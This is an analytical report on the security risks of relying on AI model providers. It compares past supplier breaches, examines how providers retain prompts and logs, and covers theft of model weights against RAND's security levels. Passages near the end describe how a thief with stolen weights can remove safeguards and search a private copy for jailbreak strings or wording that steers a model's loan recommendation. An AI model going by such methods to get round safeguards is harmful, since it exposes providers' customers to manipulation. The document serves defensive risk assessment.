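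The attackers chose whom to pursue from the rest. In a joint statement published by the cybersecurity agency CISA (2021), US agencies described the attackers as probably Russian and their purpose as intelligence gathering. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had actually hacked fewer than 100 customers. The company had an interest in a low figure, but the government's count was similar, at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or roughly one in every 170 customers that downloaded the update.

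Customers of a model provider accept whatever comes through its update channel, as Orion customers did, but they have fewer ways to avoid a tainted update. About 15,000 Orion customers were safe because they had not downloaded a tainted version, and others because they had isolated the program. Customers of a hosted model can do neither, because the provider decides when to switch to a new version and the service works only over a connection. The two cases also differ in what attackers gain. Orion ran inside the customer's network, often with wide access, while a tampered model stays on the provider's servers and can harm a customer only through its answers and the tools the customer has given it.

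### Microsoft Exchange Online (2023)

Exchange Online is Microsoft's hosted email service. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the email servers accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone with the key can therefore make tokens without knowing any passwords. In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, had such a key. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

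The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but did not. Its staff replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped after a large cloud outage linked to the procedure. Microsoft had no alert for old keys that were still active. Because of a separate flaw, the email servers of companies and governments also accepted login tokens signed with the consumer key. With the key and this flaw, an attacker could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

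The group used this power sparingly. It entered mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The first known access was on May 15. A month later, the State Department's analysts noticed something odd and contacted Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion. The department had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. Few if any other victims had such logs, and Microsoft could not supply them afterwards because it had not collected them. The standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before May 15.

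Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24 and almost immediately saw the group return to phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into accounts. This one repair protected every customer, which is the advantage of a central provider. But until then, no customer could lock the attackers out by changing its passwords. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department on June 21, five days after the State Department's warning, that the group had taken Commerce's data.

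The board called the intrusion preventable and found that other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key but still did not know how or when it had happened when the board finished its review. The company had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and realized soon afterwards that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024. A customer who chose Microsoft for its security budget could not have known about these problems in advance. The case is strong evidence against assuming that a large provider's defenses match its resources.

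This case comes closest of the five to a compromise of everything a model provider holds. AI companies also use keys and staff accounts that their internal systems accept, and how many customers a stolen one would expose depends on how the company has divided its systems. The comparison is weaker for stored data, because a mailbox may hold ten years of email, while a model provider may delete prompts after a few weeks or, under some contracts, not store them at all.

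### MOVEit (2023)

MOVEit is a product for transferring large files, made by Progress Software and used by thousands of organizations. A criminal group called Cl0p found a flaw in it that the company did not know about. The group was stealing files by May 27, 2023, the start of a holiday weekend in the United States. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Progress sent a warning on May 30 and released a fix the next day. A senior US official said that many organizations installed the fix before anyone attacked them.

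Compiling the list of victims of the MOVEit breach took a year, although the theft itself took only days. Emsisoft, a security company, had counted 597 affected organizations in early August 2023. Its *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* lists 2,773 organizations and 95.8 million people as of June 2024, with some people probably counted more than once.

Most of these organizations may never have used MOVEit themselves. Cybersecurity Dive calculated that 84% of the known victims lost data through an outside vendor. By that figure, Cl0p stole directly from only about 430 of the roughly 2,700 victims known at the time. Emsisoft describes victims who used a vendor that used a contractor that used a subcontractor that used MOVEit. Some universities lost data several times, through a student records service, a pension company and health insurers.

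Some organizations depended on MOVEit indirectly, as a bank depends on a model provider when its contract-review tool and call-center assistant both run on the same model. Otherwise MOVEit is a poor match for a model provider, because many customers ran the product on their own servers and had to install the fix themselves. If a single company had hosted it for everyone, that company could have fixed the flaw for all customers on May 31, but the thieves could also have had access to every customer's files for the four days before that.

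### Snowflake customers (2024)

Snowflake stores companies' databases in the cloud. Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (2024) reports that at the end of 2023, criminals learned that many large companies protected huge amounts of customer data there with little more than a username and password. The criminals then searched criminal markets for Snowflake passwords that malware had already stolen, in some cases from computers that contractors also used for personal tasks.

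The security firm Mandiant found that login credentials for about 80% of the accounts the attackers entered had leaked earlier, SecurityWeek reports. The customers had not changed the passwords, required a second login check or limited access to approved network addresses. Mandiant first noticed the campaign in April 2024 and saw no novel or sophisticated technique in it, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

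One of the thieves, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty in August 2026. The U.S. Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* dates the thefts from February to October 2024, so they continued for months after Mandiant discovered them. The thieves stole billions of records from at least 165 customers and collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms.

Despite the wording of that title, Snowflake said that no weakness in its products was to blame, TechTarget reported, and Mandiant's findings support this. Each customer made its own mistake, but all of them made it on the same service, so the thieves could repeat one method 165 times. Snowflake had allowed accounts without a second login check and later made the check compulsory, as Krebs on Security (2026) notes. A shared provider's default settings can therefore allow or prevent a mass breach, even when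 nobody breaks into the provider.

Losses from such thefts are hard to measure. For the Snowflake thefts, the Justice Department counted over $9.5 million in losses to the companies, excluding any to the 100 million or more individuals whose data they held. For MOVEit, Emsisoft multiplied the number of people affected by $165, IBM's average cost per stolen record, and got $15.8 billion, which it offered only as an illustration. The same calculation would put the Snowflake losses at $16.5 billion, more than 1,700 times the Justice Department's figure. The true loss is probably far from both figures, since court figures cover only what prosecutors can document and a per-record average from ordinary breaches is a poor guide to enormous ones.

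Customers of model providers can make the same mistakes. A thief with an employee's password to a chat product could read saved conversations and use any connectors the employee had set up. A stolen API key usually exposes less, because it lets the thief send new requests but may not give access to old ones. Snowflake accounts held whole customer databases in organized tables, which are easier to sell than scattered conversations.

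### Change Healthcare (2024)

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between US pharmacies, doctors, hospitals and insurers. It processed 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association (2024). The *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), given to Congress by the then chief executive of Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, describes the attack. On February 12, criminals used a stolen login on a remote-access portal that had no second login check. They moved through the company's systems and copied data. On February 21 they encrypted the systems. The company did not know how they had got in, so it disconnected its data centers.

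The attackers had been inside for nine days before the company found out, and it did so only because they revealed themselves. Witty also said that UnitedHealth repelled more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. A provider can therefore have a very good overall record and still leave one portal without a basic protection.

Pharmacies had to submit claims by hand, and medical practices struggled to pay staff. Of nearly 1,000 hospitals that answered the American Hospital Association's survey, 94% reported some financial impact, according to Fierce Healthcare. That figure may overstate the harm, because the association represents hospitals and those in the most trouble may have been the most likely to reply. But by late April UnitedHealth had also advanced more than $6.5 billion to health care providers in early payments and interest-free loans. Witty said Change processed about 6% of all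 payments, so its share of that one market would have been a poor guide to the damage.

The reported number of people whose data the thieves took grew for well over a year. Change's first official report, in July 2024, gave a placeholder of 500, the minimum for a public listing. A year later the company reported about 192.7 million, according to *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* from the US Department of Health and Human Services.

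Like Change Healthcare, a model provider keeps many customers' data in one place, and an outage there could stop them all at once. Most customers could probably go longer without a model than a pharmacy can go without payment, at least while staff still know how to do the work. That would be less true of a hospital that had handed its billing to AI agents.

### The gap between reachable and exploited customers

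| Case | What the attackers obtained | Customers reachable | Customers exploited | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Malicious code inside customers' networks | Up to 18,000 | About 100 | Almost nine months |
| Exchange Online | A key for forging logins | Essentially every account | 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts | About a month |
| MOVEit | Files on servers running the product | Thousands, the exact number unknown | 2,773 known, mostly through vendors | Three days |
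| Snowflake | Passwords to separate accounts | Unknown | At least 165 | About two months |
| Change Healthcare | Central data and control of the systems | Nearly everyone connected | Nearly everyone connected | Nine days |

The gap is widest for the two spying campaigns and disappears at Change. Much of the difference comes from how much work each additional victim required. At Change, the criminals copied data that was already in one place, and the shutdown hit every customer without further effort on their part. The SolarWinds attackers had to enter each chosen network, explore it and decide what to take.

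If ten people work 40 hours a week for 30 weeks, they have 12,000 hours. If each victim takes 100 hours, that is enough time for 120 victims, even if 18,000 are within reach. These figures are invented, but they show that a team of ordinary size could not have exploited most of the networks open to it.

Spies also want to stay hidden. If each victim has a chance *d* of noticing the intrusion and raising the alarm, the chance that a campaign remains secret after *k* victims is

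(1 − *d*)ᵏ

If each victim independently has a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none does is 37% after 100 victims and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. A spy who wants to read one ministry's email for a year therefore has good reason not to attack the other 999 organizations. Microsoft believed that Storm-0558 had limited itself in this way, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. Even so, a victim raised the alarm in both spying cases. In the SolarWinds attack it was a security company, and in the Storm-0558 attack it was a customer with unusually good logs.

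Cl0p had no such reason to hold back. It stole as much as it could before Progress released a patch, then threatened to publish the files. The number of victims in this kind of theft depends mainly on how many organizations the attacker can reach in the first few days.

### Whether AI agents would narrow the gap

AI agents would mainly reduce the hours people spend on each victim. If each took one hour instead of 100, the ten-person team could exploit 12,000 networks. At the AI Security Institute's median model cost of $168 per simulated network, working through 18,000 networks would cost about $3 million. Real networks would cost more, but an intelligence service could pay several times that sum.

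A spy who used agents on every reachable network would probably lose access to all of them within days, so secrecy would still matter. Agents could make it matter less, however, by working on thousands of networks at once and finishing before anyone could respond. Attackers are already moving faster. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in attacks fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Google also saw attackers use AI to gather information about targets, though its figures do not separate the effect of AI from other causes.

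Two features of a model provider would make automation more useful to an attacker. Its logs contain free-form text, such as a lawyer's doubts about a case or a draft takeover offer. People would need years to search millions of such conversations, but another model could pick out the valuable ones. The provider's agents also have permission to act inside customers' systems, so an attacker who controlled them would not have to break into each customer's network separately. A single instruction to find and copy unpublished financial results could work at thousands of companies, even if their systems are arranged differently.

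Automation would also help defenders. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analyzed the mailbox log that exposed Storm-0558, and that smaller ones would find doing so difficult. Agents could read such logs for them, which would raise *d* and make large campaigns harder to hide. Automation therefore seems likely to narrow the gap most for quick thefts, where an alarm comes too late, and least for spying that has to stay secret for months.

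### Why famous breaches give no yearly probability

These cases are not enough to estimate *p*, the yearly chance that attackers compromise a given provider, because nobody counted the comparable suppliers that attackers failed to enter. Five large breaches in five years average one a year. That makes *p* 2% if 50 suppliers are important enough to have caused such a breach, and 0.2% if 500 are. Most of the argument about centralization depends on which of those two numbers is right.

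The numerator is uncertain too. It would be higher if it included other supplier breaches, such as the 2025 thefts through the sales tool Salesloft Drift, or intrusions that nobody has discovered. Without the State Department's extra logs, the Exchange Online breach might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

Famous cases are also unusually large, because their size made them famous. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which collects official breach notices, counted 4,080 separate breaches in US notices filed in 2025, affecting at least 375 million people. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare accounted for more than half of those people. The other 4,079 breaches averaged about 45,000 people each. A sound estimate of *p* would require listing suppliers before anyone knew which of them attackers would breach, then counting the breaches over many years.

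## Prompts, files and logs held by providers

How much data attackers can steal from a model provider depends largely on what it is storing when they break in. The amount stored varies with the product, the contract and sometimes the model. Customers have little influence over a provider's defenses, but they can often arrange for it to store less of their data.

### Why providers store customers' data

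Some products need stored data to work. A lawyer who returns to a chat expects to find last week's messages. An agent that spends hours on a loan file has to save what it has read and done so it can resume after an interruption, and the bank may later need that record to find out why the agent acted as it did. Files can outlast their chats. If a ChatGPT user saves a file separately, deleting the chat doesn't delete the file, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

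Providers also keep prompts and answers to catch misuse. A hacker can split an attack into small tasks that look harmless individually and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this tactic as the reason for the 30-day retention introduced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic adds that stolen customer credentials are hard to spot without monitoring traffic for unusual behavior. The logs can therefore help protect a customer whose key has been stolen, but they can also expose that customer's prompts and answers if someone breaks into the provider.

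When a model on Google's cloud uses Google Search, Google stores the search queries for up to three days for debugging. When it uses Google Maps, Google stores the prompts and answers for 30 days. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes no way to turn off either kind of storage while using the feature. All three companies promise not to train on business customers' API or cloud data without permission.

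### How long OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep it

The table shows the main terms in late 2026. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to 5 years if the user allows training | 18 months by default, but up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat |
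| Business requests through an API | Usually 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days on the developer API, less for most requests on Google Cloud |
| Files and agents' records | Usually until the customer deletes them | Usually until the customer deletes them | Varies, for example 7 days for the Deep Research agent |
| Content flagged as possible misuse | Longer than 30 days if necessary, with no fixed limit | Up to 2 years | Up to 90 days for most Google models on Google Cloud |
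| Zero data retention | With approval, for some features | With approval, for some features, but not by default for the most capable models | On Google Cloud, if the customer changes several settings and avoids some features |

The five-year limit in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* applies to chats in a form that no longer identifies the user. Google (2025) likewise disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, but it keeps them even if the user deletes the original. These consumer terms also apply when a bank employee pastes a loan file into a personal account, whatever the bank's own contract provides.

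Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my organization's data?* to delete API requests and answers within 30 days. Its *API and data retention* says the company does not retain them by default, except for its most capable models. The two statements are compatible because 30 days is a maximum, but a cautious customer would plan for the data being kept that long.

How long Google keeps data depends on how the customer reaches the model. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a 55-day retention period for everything sent through the developer API. On Google Cloud, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only when a filter detects something suspicious, and it exempts customers that have signed a master agreement. But Google Cloud normally keeps every prompt and answer for up to 30 days when customers use the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models it hosts.

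Providers can keep records of agent sessions much longer than ordinary requests. Anthropic stores transcripts of agent sessions run on employees' computers for six years so that business customers can check compliance, unless the customer has set its own limit. As at Snowflake, such defaults probably matter more than the options a customer could choose.

### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is a contract term that bars the provider from storing a customer's prompts and answers after processing, apart from stated exceptions. The provider's servers still process the text in readable form. When Google Cloud applies the term to OpenAI's models, it may hold text in temporary memory for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and it still records how much the customer used the service. An intruder who gained access a week later would find those usage figures but not the prompts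 or answers.

The agreement covers only certain features. OpenAI's exclusions include stored files, saved conversations and its hosted agents. Anthropic excludes files and the agents it hosts, but its software usually accepts requests that use excluded features, so a developer could take a bank's data outside the agreement without seeing an error. The agreement also doesn't carry over when a customer uses the same model through another supplier. A firm with OpenAI's approval for direct use must get approval again to use the same models through Google Cloud.

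Zero retention has exceptions even for eligible features. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse, which it must report by law. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models, with written notice.

In 2026 it became harder to use the most capable models with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic requires at least 30 days of retention on every platform. Some customers can get a temporary exemption while Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze the logs there and send warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier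 models* (2026) announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer receives the full alert.

Both systems replace one large pool of logs with many smaller ones, so a single break-in would expose less. But each customer then has to protect its own logs, and some will do it badly. The monitoring software also has to read the text, so an intruder who took control of that software might be able to read it too.

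### From days kept to records exposed

If a customer sends R requests a day and the provider keeps each for D days, the number of records stored at any moment is

Records = R × D

If a bank has 2,000 employees who each generate 50 requests a day, it sends its AI provider 100,000 requests a day. A provider that keeps each request for 30 days holds 3 million of the bank's records at any time. Keeping them for only one day would reduce that to 100,000, so a thief who copied everything in a single night would get 97% fewer records.

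Short retention reduces the number of stolen records by a smaller percentage if the intruder stays. If a provider stores R new records a day and keeps each for D days, an intruder who copies the existing records on arrival and then every new one for T days gets R × (D + T) records. At 100,000 new records a day, a 30-day intrusion exposes 6 million records with 30-day retention and 3.1 million with one-day retention, a 48% reduction. Short retention therefore works best when the provider also detects intrusions quickly.

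Exceptions to retention limits can also account for much of the data a provider holds. If filters flag one request in 1,000 and the provider keeps flagged requests for two years, it holds 73,000 flagged records from this bank. That adds little to the 3 million records held under 30-day retention, but it is almost three-quarters of the 100,000 held under one-day retention. Under zero retention, flagged records would be almost all the provider holds, and they might be unusually sensitive, since a filter for hacking could easily flag a security team's legitimate work.

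The number of records a provider holds is a poor guide to how much each one reveals. If an agent makes 40 calls on a loan file, adding one page each time and resending the earlier ones, the provider receives 820 pages (1 + 2 + … + 40), but only 40 of them are different. A thief who stole only the last request would have all 40.

### When a court orders a provider to keep data

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule during a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. The Decoder reported that she had found reason to believe deletion could destroy evidence.

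The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had stored nothing to preserve. Some companies thought the order might put OpenAI in breach of contract, since OpenAI would now keep their confidential data for longer.

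OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. If the bank in the example had been an ordinary API customer, OpenAI would have held about 166 days of its records by then (the usual 30 plus the 136 since the order), or 16.6 million records instead of 3 million. In October 2025 OpenAI was still storing some data from April to September, but none from conversations originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data.

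The newspapers also asked to examine ChatGPT conversations, requesting 120 million at one point and, according to OpenAI, 1.4 billion at another, before the dispute narrowed to 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers. The sample could still have included employees' chats from personal accounts.

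On November 7, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample with identifying details removed. She refused in December to reconsider, finding that OpenAI had not shown how the order endangered users' privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rejection of that offer, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business, so the sample is a tiny part of what it holds.

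In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and, they alleged, concealing tools that could search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the accusations and said it needed to protect its users. Deleting logs quickly protects customers by leaving less data for thieves to steal, but it can expose a provider to accusations of destroying evidence. In early November the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

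### Why pooled logs are worth more than one firm's files

A breach of an AI provider could expose several sides of the same business deal, while a breach of a law firm exposes what that firm's clients are doing. The provider's logs might contain a buyer's takeover plan, the target company's legal questions about resisting it, and a bank's financing model, though no single company involved has all three. If the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, is 0.30, two companies on opposite sides of a deal have about a three in ten chance of sharing a provider, assuming each chooses independently and in proportion to market share.

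Some records also help a thief break into other systems. Programmers paste configuration files into prompts when something doesn't work, and those files often contain passwords or secret keys. If one record in 10,000 held a working password, the bank's 3 million records would contain 300. Many such secrets have a recognizable format, so a simple text search would find them.

A simple search would not find a takeover plan. A person reading one record a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to read the 3 million records. A thief could instead run a small model over them. If the model cost 10 cents per million text fragments and each record had 2,000 fragments, reading everything would cost about $600. For a provider that stores 30 billion records, it would cost about $6 million.

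Getting that much data out is harder, because 30 billion records of 8 kilobytes each fill 240 terabytes, and a transfer of that size might well set off an alarm. A careful thief would search the logs on the provider's servers and copy only the useful ones. Much of the rest would be worthless, because most prompts are routine and plans go out of date.

### Unpublished security flaws

Some of a provider's secrets come from its own research. The leading models can find security flaws, and a description of a flaw is useful to attackers until someone fixes the flaw. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their tests of unreleased models had separately turned up mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that internet services rely on. The newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses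 posed no immediate threat to the public.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also tightened security around their most capable models, perhaps because someone who stole one could repeat the discovery. Outsiders cannot judge how much damage a theft of the findings would do, because the companies have not named the algorithms. But such a theft could harm organizations that have never used either company's models, and a theft of customer logs is much less likely to harm them.

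Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July 2026 it published an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time, so publishing them gave criminals little to exploit.

A provider's logs can also contain details of security flaws in its customers' systems. The financial technology company FIS, for example, has tested its own systems with Anthropic's models. Suppose a company's agent finds 20 flaws a day and engineers take 15 days to repair each one, so that 300 are open at any time. Logs kept for 30 days would cover all 300, while logs kept for one day would cover only the latest 20, unless the agent's later requests repeated older ones.

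### What has leaked so far

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's chats. The cause was a bug in open-source software that the service used to fetch stored data quickly. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in a shared connection, and the next user on that connection could receive it. A change OpenAI made that day had greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

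Some users may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. For 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period, the bug may have exposed names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiration dates of payment cards. The incident involved no attacker and shows that an ordinary programming error can cause a provider to mix up customers' data.

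In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys, and anyone who found it could have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, but it is not publicly known whether anyone else had already copied the data. The case is weak evidence about better-established providers, because DeepSeek had just become famous and its security may have lagged behind its growth.

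Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or showed in November 2025 that an attack they called Whisper Leak can extract some information from a model's encrypted answers without breaking the encryption. Models usually send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each data packet, which vary with the text.

Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They sent the questions to 28 models and trained programs to recognize the money-laundering conversations from only the size and timing of the recorded packets. For many models, the programs scored above 98% on a measure that accounts for both missed conversations and false alarms. The researchers also estimated how the programs would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were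 about money laundering. For many models, a program could be set to avoid false alarms entirely and still catch 5 to 20% of the money-laundering conversations.

An eavesdropper would need access to the network traffic, which an internet company or a government might have, and would learn the topic but not the words. The experiment also tested only one topic. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random filler to answers so that packet sizes revealed less. Zero data retention does not protect against this attack, because the eavesdropper records the traffic as it passes.

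As of early December 2026, no mass theft of customers' conversations from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is publicly known. A 2025 intrusion at OpenAI's supplier Mixpanel and a 2026 intrusion at Anthropic by the security company Cathedral exposed some customers' account details, but no exposure of conversations has been reported. A theft could have gone unnoticed, however, because copying a log leaves the original in place.

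## Stolen models and altered models

A leading model's weights take up far less space than the logs of its users' conversations. The size of the file is the count of the numbers in it, called parameters, multiplied by the bytes that each one occupies. For a model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each,

Size = 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

The figure of a trillion parameters is an assumption, because the leading labs rarely publish parameter counts. But the research organization RAND (2024) estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the largest models took up terabytes, and Anthropic described its own weights as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive, while the 30 billion log records in the earlier example would fill 120 times as much space.

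Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data center, it takes 27 minutes. A thief can also halve the file's size by rounding the numbers in it, which usually makes the model only slightly worse.

Because the file is large, providers can still make it harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave their systems. Anthropic does this on the systems that hold its weights, so that copying them takes longer and is easier to notice. At 10 megabits per second, the example file would take 18.5 days. A provider's normal output is mostly text, which takes up little space. A billion answers a day at 2 kilobytes each would add up to 2 terabytes, so a thief who disguised the weights as 1% of this traffic would need 100 days. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about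 such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would not stop thieves and would hinder legitimate work.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model gets a capability that was expensive to build. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. To run the stolen copy, the thief needs only suitable computers and knowledge of the model's internal structure, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

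The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. If so, a criminal with a stolen closed model may be only about half a year ahead of criminals who wait for a free model with similar abilities. That lead could still be very valuable to an intelligence service or a rival lab, and it would be longer if the model was stolen before its release.

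The thief also escapes the provider's safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI lab, warns that someone with access to the weights can remove most safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters, are separate from the weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Anthropic sells Fable 5 widely, with broader filters, but offers Mythos 5 only by invitation because of its hacking ability. Someone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5.

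The main danger to the provider's customers is what a thief can learn by experimenting on a private copy. An attacker who tests a hosted model must send every attempt to the provider, which may notice and close the account. On a private copy, the attacker can make millions of attempts unseen and calculate how each change in wording shifts the model's answer. In 2023, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues used such calculations on open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models obey harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on models the researchers could not inspect, though rarely on Anthropic's.

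Someone who stole a model's weights could test attacks on that model directly, instead of relying on attacks developed on a different model to transfer. For example, a fraudulent borrower with a stolen copy could adjust the wording of a haulage company's accounts until the copy reliably recommended the loan, and then submit the accounts to a bank that used the same model. The provider's filters might catch the wording, and the bank's credit committee might reject the loan anyway. But the attack would already have been tested on the bank's model, and the provider could take weeks or months to replace that model.

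### RAND's five security levels

The scale that labs most often use to discuss the protection of model weights comes from a 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used most of these methods against real targets. Some of the methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

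RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login check, logs of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two independent layers of defense, tools that let staff use the weights without copying them |
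| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | Four independent layers, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Eight independent layers, weights outside production on a completely isolated network |

A lab's security level depends on its weakest point, so excellent software security does not make up for a technician who can be bribed or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. According to RAND, eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

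RAND judged that reaching SL5 was impossible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are best read as informed proposals, since nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

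### What the leading labs say they can stop

In February 2026, Anthropic said its protections were designed to stop most attackers outside government, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state programs that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders with access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim falls between SL2 and SL3.

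Anthropic lists ten controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights and allowing only approved software on staff devices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* repeats the exclusions and adds that no leading AI developer can yet stop the most capable states. The company removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version. That may keep useful information from thieves, but it also prevents customers from judging how well those controls work.

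In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard to "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. This level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the lab's policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets AI laws in California and the European Union. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's measures include encrypting the weights and requiring several people's approval, and that the company's controls align with common security standards. Customers can use such standards to check that a company follows sound procedures, but not to learn which attackers it could stop.

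The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, and they cover aims more than results, though the labs' admissions of weaknesses make them more believable. A bank can reasonably conclude that its provider's weights are hard for an ordinary criminal group to steal, but that a determined intelligence service might succeed.

The labs' own forecasts suggest that this will not be enough for much longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry-wide security of roughly SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own, because it argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their security while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

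Anthropic considers automation on that scale plausible as soon as early 2027, but it aims to broadly strengthen its internal security by July 1, 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated systems in the near future, so the obstacles may be smaller than it had thought.

It is difficult for a company to isolate a model that it sells as a service over the internet. Customers have to reach the model, and every group of servers that answers them needs a complete copy of the weights. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Someone who stole the weights from any one of those places would have the same model.

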